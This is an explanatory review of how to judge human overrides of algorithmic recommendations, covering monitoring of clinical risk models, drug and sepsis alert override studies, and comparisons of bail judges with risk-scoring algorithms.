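*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines when a hospital can still use untreated patients to tell whether a model is getting worse. In principle, the hospital could correct the sample by weighting each untreated patient by the inverse of their chance of going untreated, so that the kinds of patient whom staff usually treat count for more. But it would have to know those chances, which shift as clinicians come to trust or distrust the model. Feng and colleagues therefore track the risk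 of a bad outcome among patients who received the same prediction, a less ambitious target than overall accuracy.

Their method is a form of CUSUM (cumulative sum). Each new untreated patient adds a small amount to a running total, based on how far the outcome differed from what was expected from earlier experience. Random differences tend to cancel out, but a lasting change pushes the total in one direction until it crosses a limit and sets off an alert. The limit adjusts as data come in, because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing and the hospital has to estimate the model's original performance.

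The method works if either of two conditions holds. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that patients with the same prediction (and the same values of any other variables the hospital includes) would have fared equally well without treatment, whether or not they received it. In other words, staff know nothing important about the patient beyond what is in the data.

The alternative, time-constant selection bias, allows staff to have private knowledge as long as its effect stays the same. Suppose 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% would deteriorate without treatment, but only 30% of the untreated ones do, because nurses notice and treat the sickest. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 45% and the gap is still ten points, the whole group's rate without treatment must have risen to 55%. A hospital that uses the untreated patients' rate for the whole group would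 underestimate the risk by ten points both times, but would measure the 15-point increase correctly.

Undisclosed overrides especially threaten this second condition. A clinician who suspects that a model is failing may rely more on bedside signs without saying so, which changes the gap just when monitoring matters most. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a shift at the same time as the model's decline, the method's power to detect the decline dropped by 30%, though they considered that exact timing unlikely.

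Trust can also delay an alert when neither condition fails. In another simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. If the model had gone wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the alert came much later than it did with less trusting clinicians, because few such patients remained untreated. If the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, trust made little difference. Ansari and colleagues cite these results to show that the method weakens as trust grows, but this is true only when the change mainly affects high-risk patients. They have a stronger objection that CUSUM detects changes in performance but does not measure how good performance is now.

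*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that a hospital has to define what it means by performance in causal terms before choosing data. For example, a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days could estimate their risk with no follow-up or their risk under the current follow-up programme. These are different quantities, and the second will change whenever the programme does.

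### A correct alarm and a prevented harm

A hospital could know a model's true sensitivity and precision and still not know how much good the model did. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, begin with a model that makes one prediction per patient and is tested on records from before anyone used it. A true positive in those records is a patient who came to harm and for whom the model would have raised an alarm. The number of true positives is the most patients the alarms could protect, because treatment will fail some patients and an alarm can't help those the model misses.

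If treatment prevents the same proportion of harm in every group of patients, the number of true positives also shows which model is better. With a treatment that works half the time, a model with 100 true positives would prevent 50 bad outcomes and a model with 80 would prevent 40. But suppose two models each have 100 true positives and 100 misses, and one identifies patients who are too ill for treatment to help, while the other identifies patients who would respond. Both models have the same sensitivity, but only the second would help prevent much harm.

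Individual overrides can be hard to judge by their outcomes. When a doctor dismisses an alarm and the patient dies, the alarm was correct, but it doesn't follow that dismissing it did any harm. The patient may have been beyond help, and the doctor may have seen that.

Alarms that can sound repeatedly during a hospital stay are even harder to evaluate from old records. An alarm on the first day might have led to treatment that changed every later reading, so the old record can't show how the rest of the stay would have gone. Schuler and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation whose "patients" are objects drifting along a line. An object has a bad outcome if it crosses a boundary. Treatment pushes it back, but the push can come too late if the object is already moving fast. With the alarm threshold at a predicted risk of 40%, the stored data contained 348 true positives, counting only each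 patient's first alarm, but switching the alarms on in a simulated trial prevented only 74 bad outcomes. At a threshold of 60%, the stored data contained 98 true positives, and the alarms did not reduce bad outcomes in the trial.

A model's measured precision also depends on what evaluators count. Schuler and colleagues applied a real hospital warning model to a large set of past admissions, with the threshold at 1%. Counting every hourly score gave a precision of 2.4%, while counting only the first alarm for each patient gave 5.9%. They recommend the first-alarm count because it at least matches a system that a hospital could run, one that stops alerting after the first alarm for each patient.

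### Predictions that fulfil themselves

A good model can look bad when people act on its warning and prevent the outcome it predicted. Withholding help because a model predicts that it would be wasted can have the reverse effect, making a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

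An invented example shows why the usual checks don't catch the mistake. Suppose 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones all used to receive radiotherapy, and 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived for six months. Under the new policy, the slow group does as well as before, but only 20 of the fast group survive. The standard measure of how well a model separates two groups is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model looks better even though 20 more patients have died.

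van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a change in AUC has no fixed meaning. If nobody used to receive a helpful treatment and the model now directs it to high-risk patients, a falling AUC is good news, because the treatment is closing the gap between high and low risk. If everybody used to receive it and the hospital now withdraws it from low-risk patients, a falling AUC is a sign of harm. An evaluator has to know the old treatment policy to interpret the number. The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated all patients alike.

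Calibration, the other standard check, is also misleading. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Hospitals want a model that is calibrated before they introduce it and stays calibrated afterwards. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that such a model has been useless for decisions. If it had led doctors to change an effective treatment for any group, that group's risk would no longer have matched the prediction. A model that every doctor overrode or ignored could be calibrated both before and after its introduction.

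They recommend that hospitals monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead of focusing on predictive accuracy. They prefer trials that give the model to some caregivers and not others, because if outcomes are only compared before and after a model's introduction, other policies may have changed at the same time.

### Retraining on outcomes that people changed

Developers often update a model with recent data to keep up with changes in patients and practice. If people acted on the old model's predictions, the new data include the results of their actions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop and notes that its effects may show only after a model has been in use for some time.

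Balcarcel and colleagues describe one such loop in an imaginary intensive care unit. A model estimates that a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The unit doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a chance below 10%. Patients like this one therefore go without it and die. When the developers retrain the model on those deaths, its estimate falls to 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the unit can't find out without offering it to them.

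Overrides would be valuable here, because a doctor who used ECMO against the rule would create one of the few data points that could correct the model. But if the log didn't show the override, the patient's survival would look like a simple prediction error.

Successful treatment can also corrupt the data used to retrain a model. On the ward in the table, patients with an alarm had a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 20% risk once staff acted on every alarm. A model retrained on the treated patients without accounting for treatment would estimate their risk at 20%. If the alarm threshold were 50%, it would stop raising alarms for them, staff might stop treating them, and the risk would return to 60%. Adding treatment to the model as an input doesn't reliably solve this. Ansari and colleagues explain that doctors tend to treat patients who are already in danger, so a model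 may associate treatment itself with high risk.

Selective labels also affect retraining. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a bail model that learns only from released defendants estimates the risk of defendants whom a human has already judged favourably, rather than of defendants in general. Suppose judges reliably detain defendants who threaten witnesses, but the database doesn't record threats. The model will learn from harmless people who look the same on paper, and will recommend releasing both groups.

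Retraining can still be reasonable. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, a fairly simple model continually retrained on untreated patients stayed close to calibrated while its AUC improved. That simulation satisfied conditional exchangeability by design. Feng and colleagues also insist on using different patients for retraining and for monitoring, because otherwise past outcomes shape the predictions being monitored.

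Another approach compares patients just above a treatment threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly identical apart from the treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this comparison to models and thresholds that change as outcomes accumulate, by accounting for the risk each version of the model would have assigned to a patient. The method assumes that neither patients nor clinicians can systematically alter the inputs to get the treatment they want. The European loan officers who re-entered applicants' debts until the rating passed violated the equivalent assumption, mostly at the threshold, where this method makes its comparison.

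### When the person had another goal

All of these calculations assume that the person had the same goal the system was designed for. Often that wasn't true, as with the pretrial officer who worried that homeless defendants might die if released. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem, in which the evaluator scores a decision on one result when the decision-maker also cared about others.

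Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that it is risky to infer a judge's prediction from the judge's decision. A judge may send someone to prison as just punishment for a grave crime, or to deter others, while expecting that this person would never reoffend. An evaluator who treats the sentence as a prediction of reoffending will record a prediction error that the judge did not make.

Researchers can reduce the problem by studying decisions in which judges have fewer legitimate goals. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues used bail decisions in a place where judges are legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A release decision there is better evidence of what the judge expected. But judges may care about things they are supposed to disregard, so Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether their results could be due to judges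 sparing defendants who had jobs or were married, and the results held up.

Suppose an evaluator somehow learned that 8 of the 20 detained defendants in the earlier example would have reoffended if released and 12 would not. The tool would have released all 20, so the judge prevented 8 offences but jailed 12 people needlessly. Whether that was better than following the tool depends on how bad a new offence is compared with a needless detention. Here, one offence would have to be worse than one and a half such detentions. D'Amour notes that the two kinds of error often harm different people. A lender loses money on a bad loan, but refusing a good borrower mainly harms the borrower, and that harm does not appear in the lender's accounts.

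## Drug alerts and diagnostic AI: what clinicians' overrides show

Prescribing software has warned clinicians about allergies, doses and drug interactions since at least 2000. Most of these warnings follow fixed rules, but machine learning now produces others, such as alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some hospitals have logged clinicians' responses to millions of alerts. The logs record how often clinicians click "override", but not whether the override was correct or whether the alert changed what the clinician did.

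### From order to click

A drug alert usually starts when a clinician orders a drug. The software compares the new drug with the patient's other medicines, allergies, age and test results, and shows an alert if one of its rules applies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes three levels of drug interaction alert at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston. For a life-threatening interaction, the clinician had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For a serious one, the clinician could cancel the order or override the alert by picking a reason from a list. Alerts about milder interactions appeared without interrupting the clinician's work.

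Accepting an alert can take several steps. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. As soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert appeared with ready-made orders for a drug and a blood test, plus an optional referral to a kidney specialist. Clicking "accept" only moved the orders to a shopping cart, where the doctor had to sign them, save them for later or cancel them. A doctor who didn't want the orders could ask for a reminder at the next visit, or override the alert and choose a reason.

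The clinics' database stored each of these steps. It also distinguished drug orders that came from the alert from matching orders the doctor had placed elsewhere in the record.

Other systems store much less. At Heidelberg University Hospital, doctors open a separate window to see alerts and never have to accept or reject them, as Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues (2024) explain in *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts*. The software doesn't record whether anyone has looked at an alert. With systems like this, researchers have to infer overrides from the orders. For example, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an academic emergency department, counted an interaction alert as overridden if the physician ordered both drugs.

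### Override rates and who is in the sample

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. The overall share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. For kidney-related alerts alone, it ranged from 12% to 87.5%.

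High override rates appear in direct observation as well as in computer logs. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed 31 months of alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Almost 80% were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several by combining warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covered three years of alerts at 36 primary care practices in the Partners network, all about drugs that can be unsafe for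 patients with poor kidney function. Slight and colleagues studied alerts about serious drug interactions at the same practices over the same period. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed passive alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul.

| Study | Alerts | Override rate | Cases reviewed | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
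|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsaidan and colleagues | 4,446,730 of eleven types | 95.2% | 307 | 79.5% |
| Cho and colleagues | 4,120 about kidney function | 78.2% | 289 | 29.4% |
| Slight and colleagues | 24,849 about serious interactions | 60.2% | 496 | 68.2% |
| Park, Chae and colleagues | 382 selected from 39,286 | 92.9% | 382 | 95.8% |

None of these samples is representative of all overrides at its hospitals. In Riyadh, the researchers reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, so duplicate-drug alerts, which were 80% of all alerts, made up 12% of the sample. In their pilot study, which selected alerts at random, they found 59% of overrides appropriate, compared with 79.5% in the main study.

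Cho and colleagues included only those who had received more than 20 kidney alerts, which ruled out 544 of 584 prescribers. They then took two thirds of their sample from the 25 who overrode most often. Slight and colleagues picked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

The Seoul team chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, because it expected these to be the least relevant. Only 28 of the 382 cases (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the hospital's other alerts may have been relevant more often.

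Override rates also vary widely between local systems. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 medication alerts from another Saudi system and found override rates of only 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit.

### How reviewers judge an override

Cho and colleagues first checked each patient's record to see whether kidney function had been low for six months or had only dipped briefly. They then looked for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, such as earlier prescriptions of a drug the prescriber said the patient had tolerated. Finally, they checked whether the prescriber had monitored the patient's response or tried a substitute. A researcher and a physician assessed each case, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

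Alsaidan and colleagues judged separately whether each alert had followed its rule and whether the doctor was right to override it. All 40 of the egg allergy alerts they reviewed had followed the rule, yet they judged 38 of the overrides appropriate, so an alert can work as designed and still give advice that doesn't suit the patient.

The results depend heavily on the reviewers' criteria. Slight and colleagues classed certain drug combinations as inappropriate without examining the patient's chart. They relied on several drug databases, including one from Partners, which also maintained the rules behind the alerts, so they were partly testing whether clinicians agreed with Partners. A 2014 study included in Poly and colleagues' review covered outpatient alerts from the same three years. In it, Nanji and several of the researchers from Slight's study judged only 12% of interaction overrides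 appropriate, compared with 68.2% in Slight's study.

Researchers often report agreement between reviewers as a kappa score, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Poly and colleagues found scores of 0.79 to 0.97, and Cho and colleagues found 0.93. But Cho's team had revised their criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of a trial batch of 50 overrides, so the high score shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were right. In Seoul, kappa was only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded well.

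Reviewers have only the chart, which leaves out some of what the doctor knew. It can also include later test results and any harm that followed, which makes hindsight hard to avoid.

Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that suggests inappropriate overrides injure patients. It found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may account for part of the gap if the reviewers knew about an event when they judged the override. The patients in the two groups may also have differed in how sick they were.

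### What the stated reasons are worth

Many hospitals ask doctors why they overrode an alert so that they can tell considered overrides from careless ones. In Riyadh, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu for 37.7% of overridden alerts. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which gives no reason either. So at least 81% of the overrides in this large log came without a clinical explanation. Doctors typed their own text for 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

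Clinicians may also give a sensible reason for an override and then not act on it. Slight and colleagues took 121 overrides that had passed their first screening and for which the clinician had chosen "will monitor as recommended". They then checked whether each patient had the relevant test within a set time, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin. Only 43 of the 121 patients (35.5%) had been monitored.

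The same study suggests that clinicians who leave no explanation may still have had a reason. For 80 overrides, clinicians had chosen "other" and typed nothing, but the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. In 47 cases, the patient had taken the two drugs together before. Someone who had only the log would probably have trusted the overrides where clinicians promised to monitor more than those with no explanation.

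Doctors who overrode the blood pressure alert most often chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", in 22.7% of the 1,243 times the alert fired. They chose "will review chart" in 15.1% and "will discuss with patient" in 14.4%. These doctors were postponing a decision more than rejecting the advice, understandably, since the alert appeared when they opened the chart. One typed that they had never met the patient. Another demanded that the alert be removed, saying it stopped them from starting the visit.

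Doctors asked for a reminder at the next visit in another 14.6% of cases where the alert fired. Samal and colleagues note that this option didn't require a reason, so some doctors may have used it to get rid of the alert.

### Clicks and later orders

The blood pressure alert was close to a failure if judged by clicks alone. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of firings. They ordered the recommended blood test from within the alert in 28.2% of firings but signed only about a third of those orders, so roughly 9% of firings led directly to a signed test. They signed no referrals to a kidney specialist.

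The alert was part of a randomised trial. For doctors in the comparison group, the software recorded when the alert would have fired but didn't show it. Doctors who saw the alert placed and signed orders in line with its advice more often (49.9%) than doctors who received no prompt (34.6%), and their patients had a significantly better change in blood pressure. Samal and colleagues conclude that the alert may have influenced doctors who dismissed it and later placed the order elsewhere.

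Samal and colleagues also found four cases in which a doctor seems to have accidentally followed the advice by signing a drug order from the alert. One patient noticed the blood pressure drug losartan on their medication list and wrote to say that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there had probably been a misunderstanding. A log of signed orders would still record that the doctor had followed the advice.

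Clinicians can also comply with an alert and then reverse their decision. In Seoul, doctors sometimes withdrew an order after an alert and later entered the same prescription again. Park, Chae and colleagues counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours. The log classed 200 of their 382 alerts as overridden, but the chart review raised the total to 355. An evaluation based on the log alone would therefore have counted 182 alerts as heeded, when doctors had overridden at least 155 of them.

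An earlier study of the department used only log data and reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in the later one. The difference is weaker evidence of hidden overrides because the later study deliberately sampled alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had also switched to a different database of rules.

Later orders are also imperfect evidence, because they can change for reasons unrelated to the alert. Bittmann and colleagues divided each Heidelberg patient's stay into 24-hour periods and checked whether an alert had disappeared from one period to the next while the patient was still receiving medication. Of 11,428 alerts, 56.1% disappeared. But a doctor who never opened the alert window might have stopped a drug because of side effects or because the course had ended. The study had no comparison group, so Bittmann and colleagues warn against treating the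 figure as an acceptance rate.

Researchers still rely on immediate responses. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, published in July 2026, counted a response only if the alert itself triggered an action, such as placing an order or opening a set of suggested orders. This measure would count a doctor who opened the suggested orders but signed none, but not one who dismissed the alert and prescribed the drug an hour later.

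### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicion

A model can seem to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting that a doctor already suspects it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model calculated a risk score from data in the patient's record, including antibiotics, so the score could rise when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them. If the patient later met the formal definition of sepsis, an evaluator would credit the model with a correct prediction. This is a form of label leakage, in which the inputs already contain clues to the answer.

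Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, as a sign that a clinician was considering sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the same model with three different cut-off times, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

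| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compared the last result to a coin toss. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score each patient had reached before the cut-off, so patients observed only briefly had fewer chances to reach a high one. Even so, the headline figure of 0.87 would have badly misled a hospital that wanted to find patients its doctors had missed.

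Epic's redesigned model, released in 2022, has done much better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed any suspicion. When the model was right, its first warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician's first relevant order, depending on the site. The finding about the first model therefore doesn't apply to the second, although more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

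A silent trial of the new model, in which clinicians didn't see the scores, gave a slightly less favourable result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, using the same definition of sepsis as Wong and colleagues. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics didn't lower the AUC, but excluding those made after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. A separate measure that reflects precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 with the lactate cut-off. This suggests that the cut-off also changed the mix of patients, so leakage may not be the only cause of the drop in AUC.

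Clinicians' suspicions affect which cases count as sepsis, as well as the model's predictions. Both studies used the Sepsis-3 definition, which in practice identifies a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If the model correctly warns of sepsis but the clinician dismisses the alert and never orders either, the database will show no sepsis case and the evaluator will count the warning as a false alarm. If an alert prompts a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them, those orders could help make a false alarm look correct.

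Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy in this way. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new model, which makes a large effect less likely. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, so those alerts may have affected the earlier rate too.

The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert four hours before that onset could therefore come three hours after many clinicians would have started treatment. Clinicians might act later on a busy ward than they said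 they would in the survey, but one who dismisses such an alert may already have started treatment.

Older alerts can make a new model's contribution even harder to isolate. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes a machine-learning alert at UF Health in Florida that suggests naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose, when a doctor signs an opioid prescription for a high-risk patient. The old rule-based naloxone alert remains active for patients the model doesn't consider high-risk, so comparing total naloxone orders across the two groups would compare the new alert with the old one rather than with no alert.

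### Bad tools and careless doctors

An alert can be useful even when clinicians override it most of the time. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested an alert that suggested adding missing diagnoses to patients' records. Clinicians followed only 22.1% of the suggestions, but in the comparison group, where the software logged the alerts without showing them, clinicians added just 2.3% of the missing diagnoses. The alert therefore raised the rate almost tenfold. It is still reasonable to suspect a bad tool in Riyadh, where the override rate was high and the software raised more than three alerts for every inpatient medication order.

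An alert can also be based on a sound medical rule but reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital. It sometimes appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. That clinician was right to dismiss it, but the dismissal doesn't show whether the admitting doctor should check the medicines.

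Researchers often attribute overrides to alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they start dismissing them all. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, cautions that an override is not the same as fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, since the clinician may have had a good reason.

The Seoul data show how hard it is to tell the difference. Reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but this is weak evidence that the doctors were careful, because 92.7% of the alerts were irrelevant and a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have done about as well. The 28 relevant alerts are a better test of attention, and doctors wrongly overrode 15 of them. The exact proportion is uncertain, though, because there were so few relevant alerts and the reviewers often disagreed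 with each other.

The kidney alerts are the strongest evidence against the clinicians, since reviewers judged 70.6% of the overrides inappropriate. Even for these alerts, a clinician's override rate was a poor guide to their judgement. The 25 most frequent overriders in the sample dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the other ten dismissed 78.9%, but reviewers found 28.4% of the first group's overrides appropriate, only slightly below the second group's 31.6%.

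## Bail and sentencing: what judges' overrides show

Many courts assign cases by rota, so defendants are matched with judges almost at random. Researchers can therefore compare judges who have seen similar defendants, which is rarely possible with doctors. But judges seldom have to explain why they departed from a recommendation, and nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

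### From score to recommendation

Most criminal risk scores, like Pennsylvania's, are points totals. Developers search old court and police records for facts that predict later arrests or missed court dates, then assign points to those facts. A separate rule turns the total into a recommendation.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that used two such scores, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The totals could reach 73 and 30 points, but the judge saw each only as a number from 1 to 6. The system recommended detention whenever the new-arrest score was 6. Otherwise it recommended release, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

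Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. The researchers' data included the recommendation, the judge and whether the defendant got out before trial, but not the judge's reasons. The data were also slightly imprecise about the judge's decision. If a judge set money bail and the defendant couldn't pay, the researchers counted the defendant as detained, so a judge who expected the defendant to pay would appear to have overridden a recommendation to release.

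In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide sentencing tool for drug, larceny and fraud offences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that a low score puts a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. The recommendation is for probation, or a shorter jail term if the state's sentencing guidelines call for prison. Judges must give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines. But the tick only adds lighter sentences to the range the guidelines allow, so a judge can ignore it and impose the usual jail term without giving a reason.

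A judge's apparent override may have been a bargain between the prosecution and the defence. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and lawyers often agreed the sentence in advance, knowing the risk score.

### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, which was 18% of all recommendations.

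A judge might override a recommendation because they disagree about who is risky, or because they want to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. To isolate the first reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. The measure is

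Δ = M − A

M is the share of the judge's released defendants who committed misconduct, meaning they missed a court date or were arrested again before their case ended. A is the share of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release who would have done so. A positive Δ means the judge did worse. Δ is zero for a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff for release.

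M comes directly from court records, but the researchers had to estimate A because the algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge jailed. They did so in three steps.

1. They took all defendants with scores below a given cutoff. If one judge had released every such defendant, that judge's misconduct rate would be the true rate for the group. It would apply to the other judges too, because chance had given them similar defendants.
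2. Few judges release everyone, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants together, the line reached a misconduct rate of 14.7%.
3. They repeated this for a series of cutoffs, which gave them A at every release rate found among the judges.

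Luck can easily make a judge with few cases look better or worse than they are, so the researchers estimated what share of judges did worse than the algorithm and did not try to grade each judge.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Angelova and colleagues report the same pattern in the 2025 journal version of their paper.

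The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct when released, the rate among those jailed would have been only about 9%, which would mean the judges jailed the safer people. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and because few defendants were jailed, a small error in it greatly changes the estimate for them. Their rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20%, and at 20% the judges would have done better than chance. The 2.4-point gap with the algorithm is more certain, with a standard error of half a point.

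The study tests how well the algorithm ranks defendants, but not whether its designers set the right cutoff for detention. It also scores all of a judge's decisions together, so a judge in the bottom 90% may still have made many good overrides.

### Testing the assumptions

The method depends on extending the line correctly. Without extending it, the researchers would have had to assume the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. As a check, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This check is informative because, at the lower scores, at least one judge had usually released everybody.

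The other main assumption is that judges were only trying to prevent misconduct. The law in this city allows bail judges no other goal, but they may have had others. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, 91% of judges did worse. They also split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse in every subgroup. These checks make it unlikely that judges were simply favouring one of those groups, but they can't rule out that a judge was lenient for another reason, such as a defendant having small children.

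In their 2018 bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues also used differences in leniency to compare judges with an algorithm, which they had built themselves. Lenient judges in New York City had released many people whom stricter judges would have jailed, so the researchers could see how such people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in simulation, replacing the judges with the algorithm, rather than having it advise them, could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of risk, not just the next most dangerous.

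Rambachan (2024) used the same New York data but assumed less about what judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is compatible with the 90% in the other city, because Rambachan's figure is a minimum that allows for judges having different goals, while Angelova and colleagues assumed a single goal and asked how many judges fell short of a particular algorithm. Rambachan also found that replacing judges with a statistical model would be an improvement in the kinds of case where they made systematic mistakes. Whether replacing them in every case would be better depends on how one weighs jailing people against the misconduct it prevents.

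### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably did worse. Even so, the stronger group's overall misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

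The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the stronger group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

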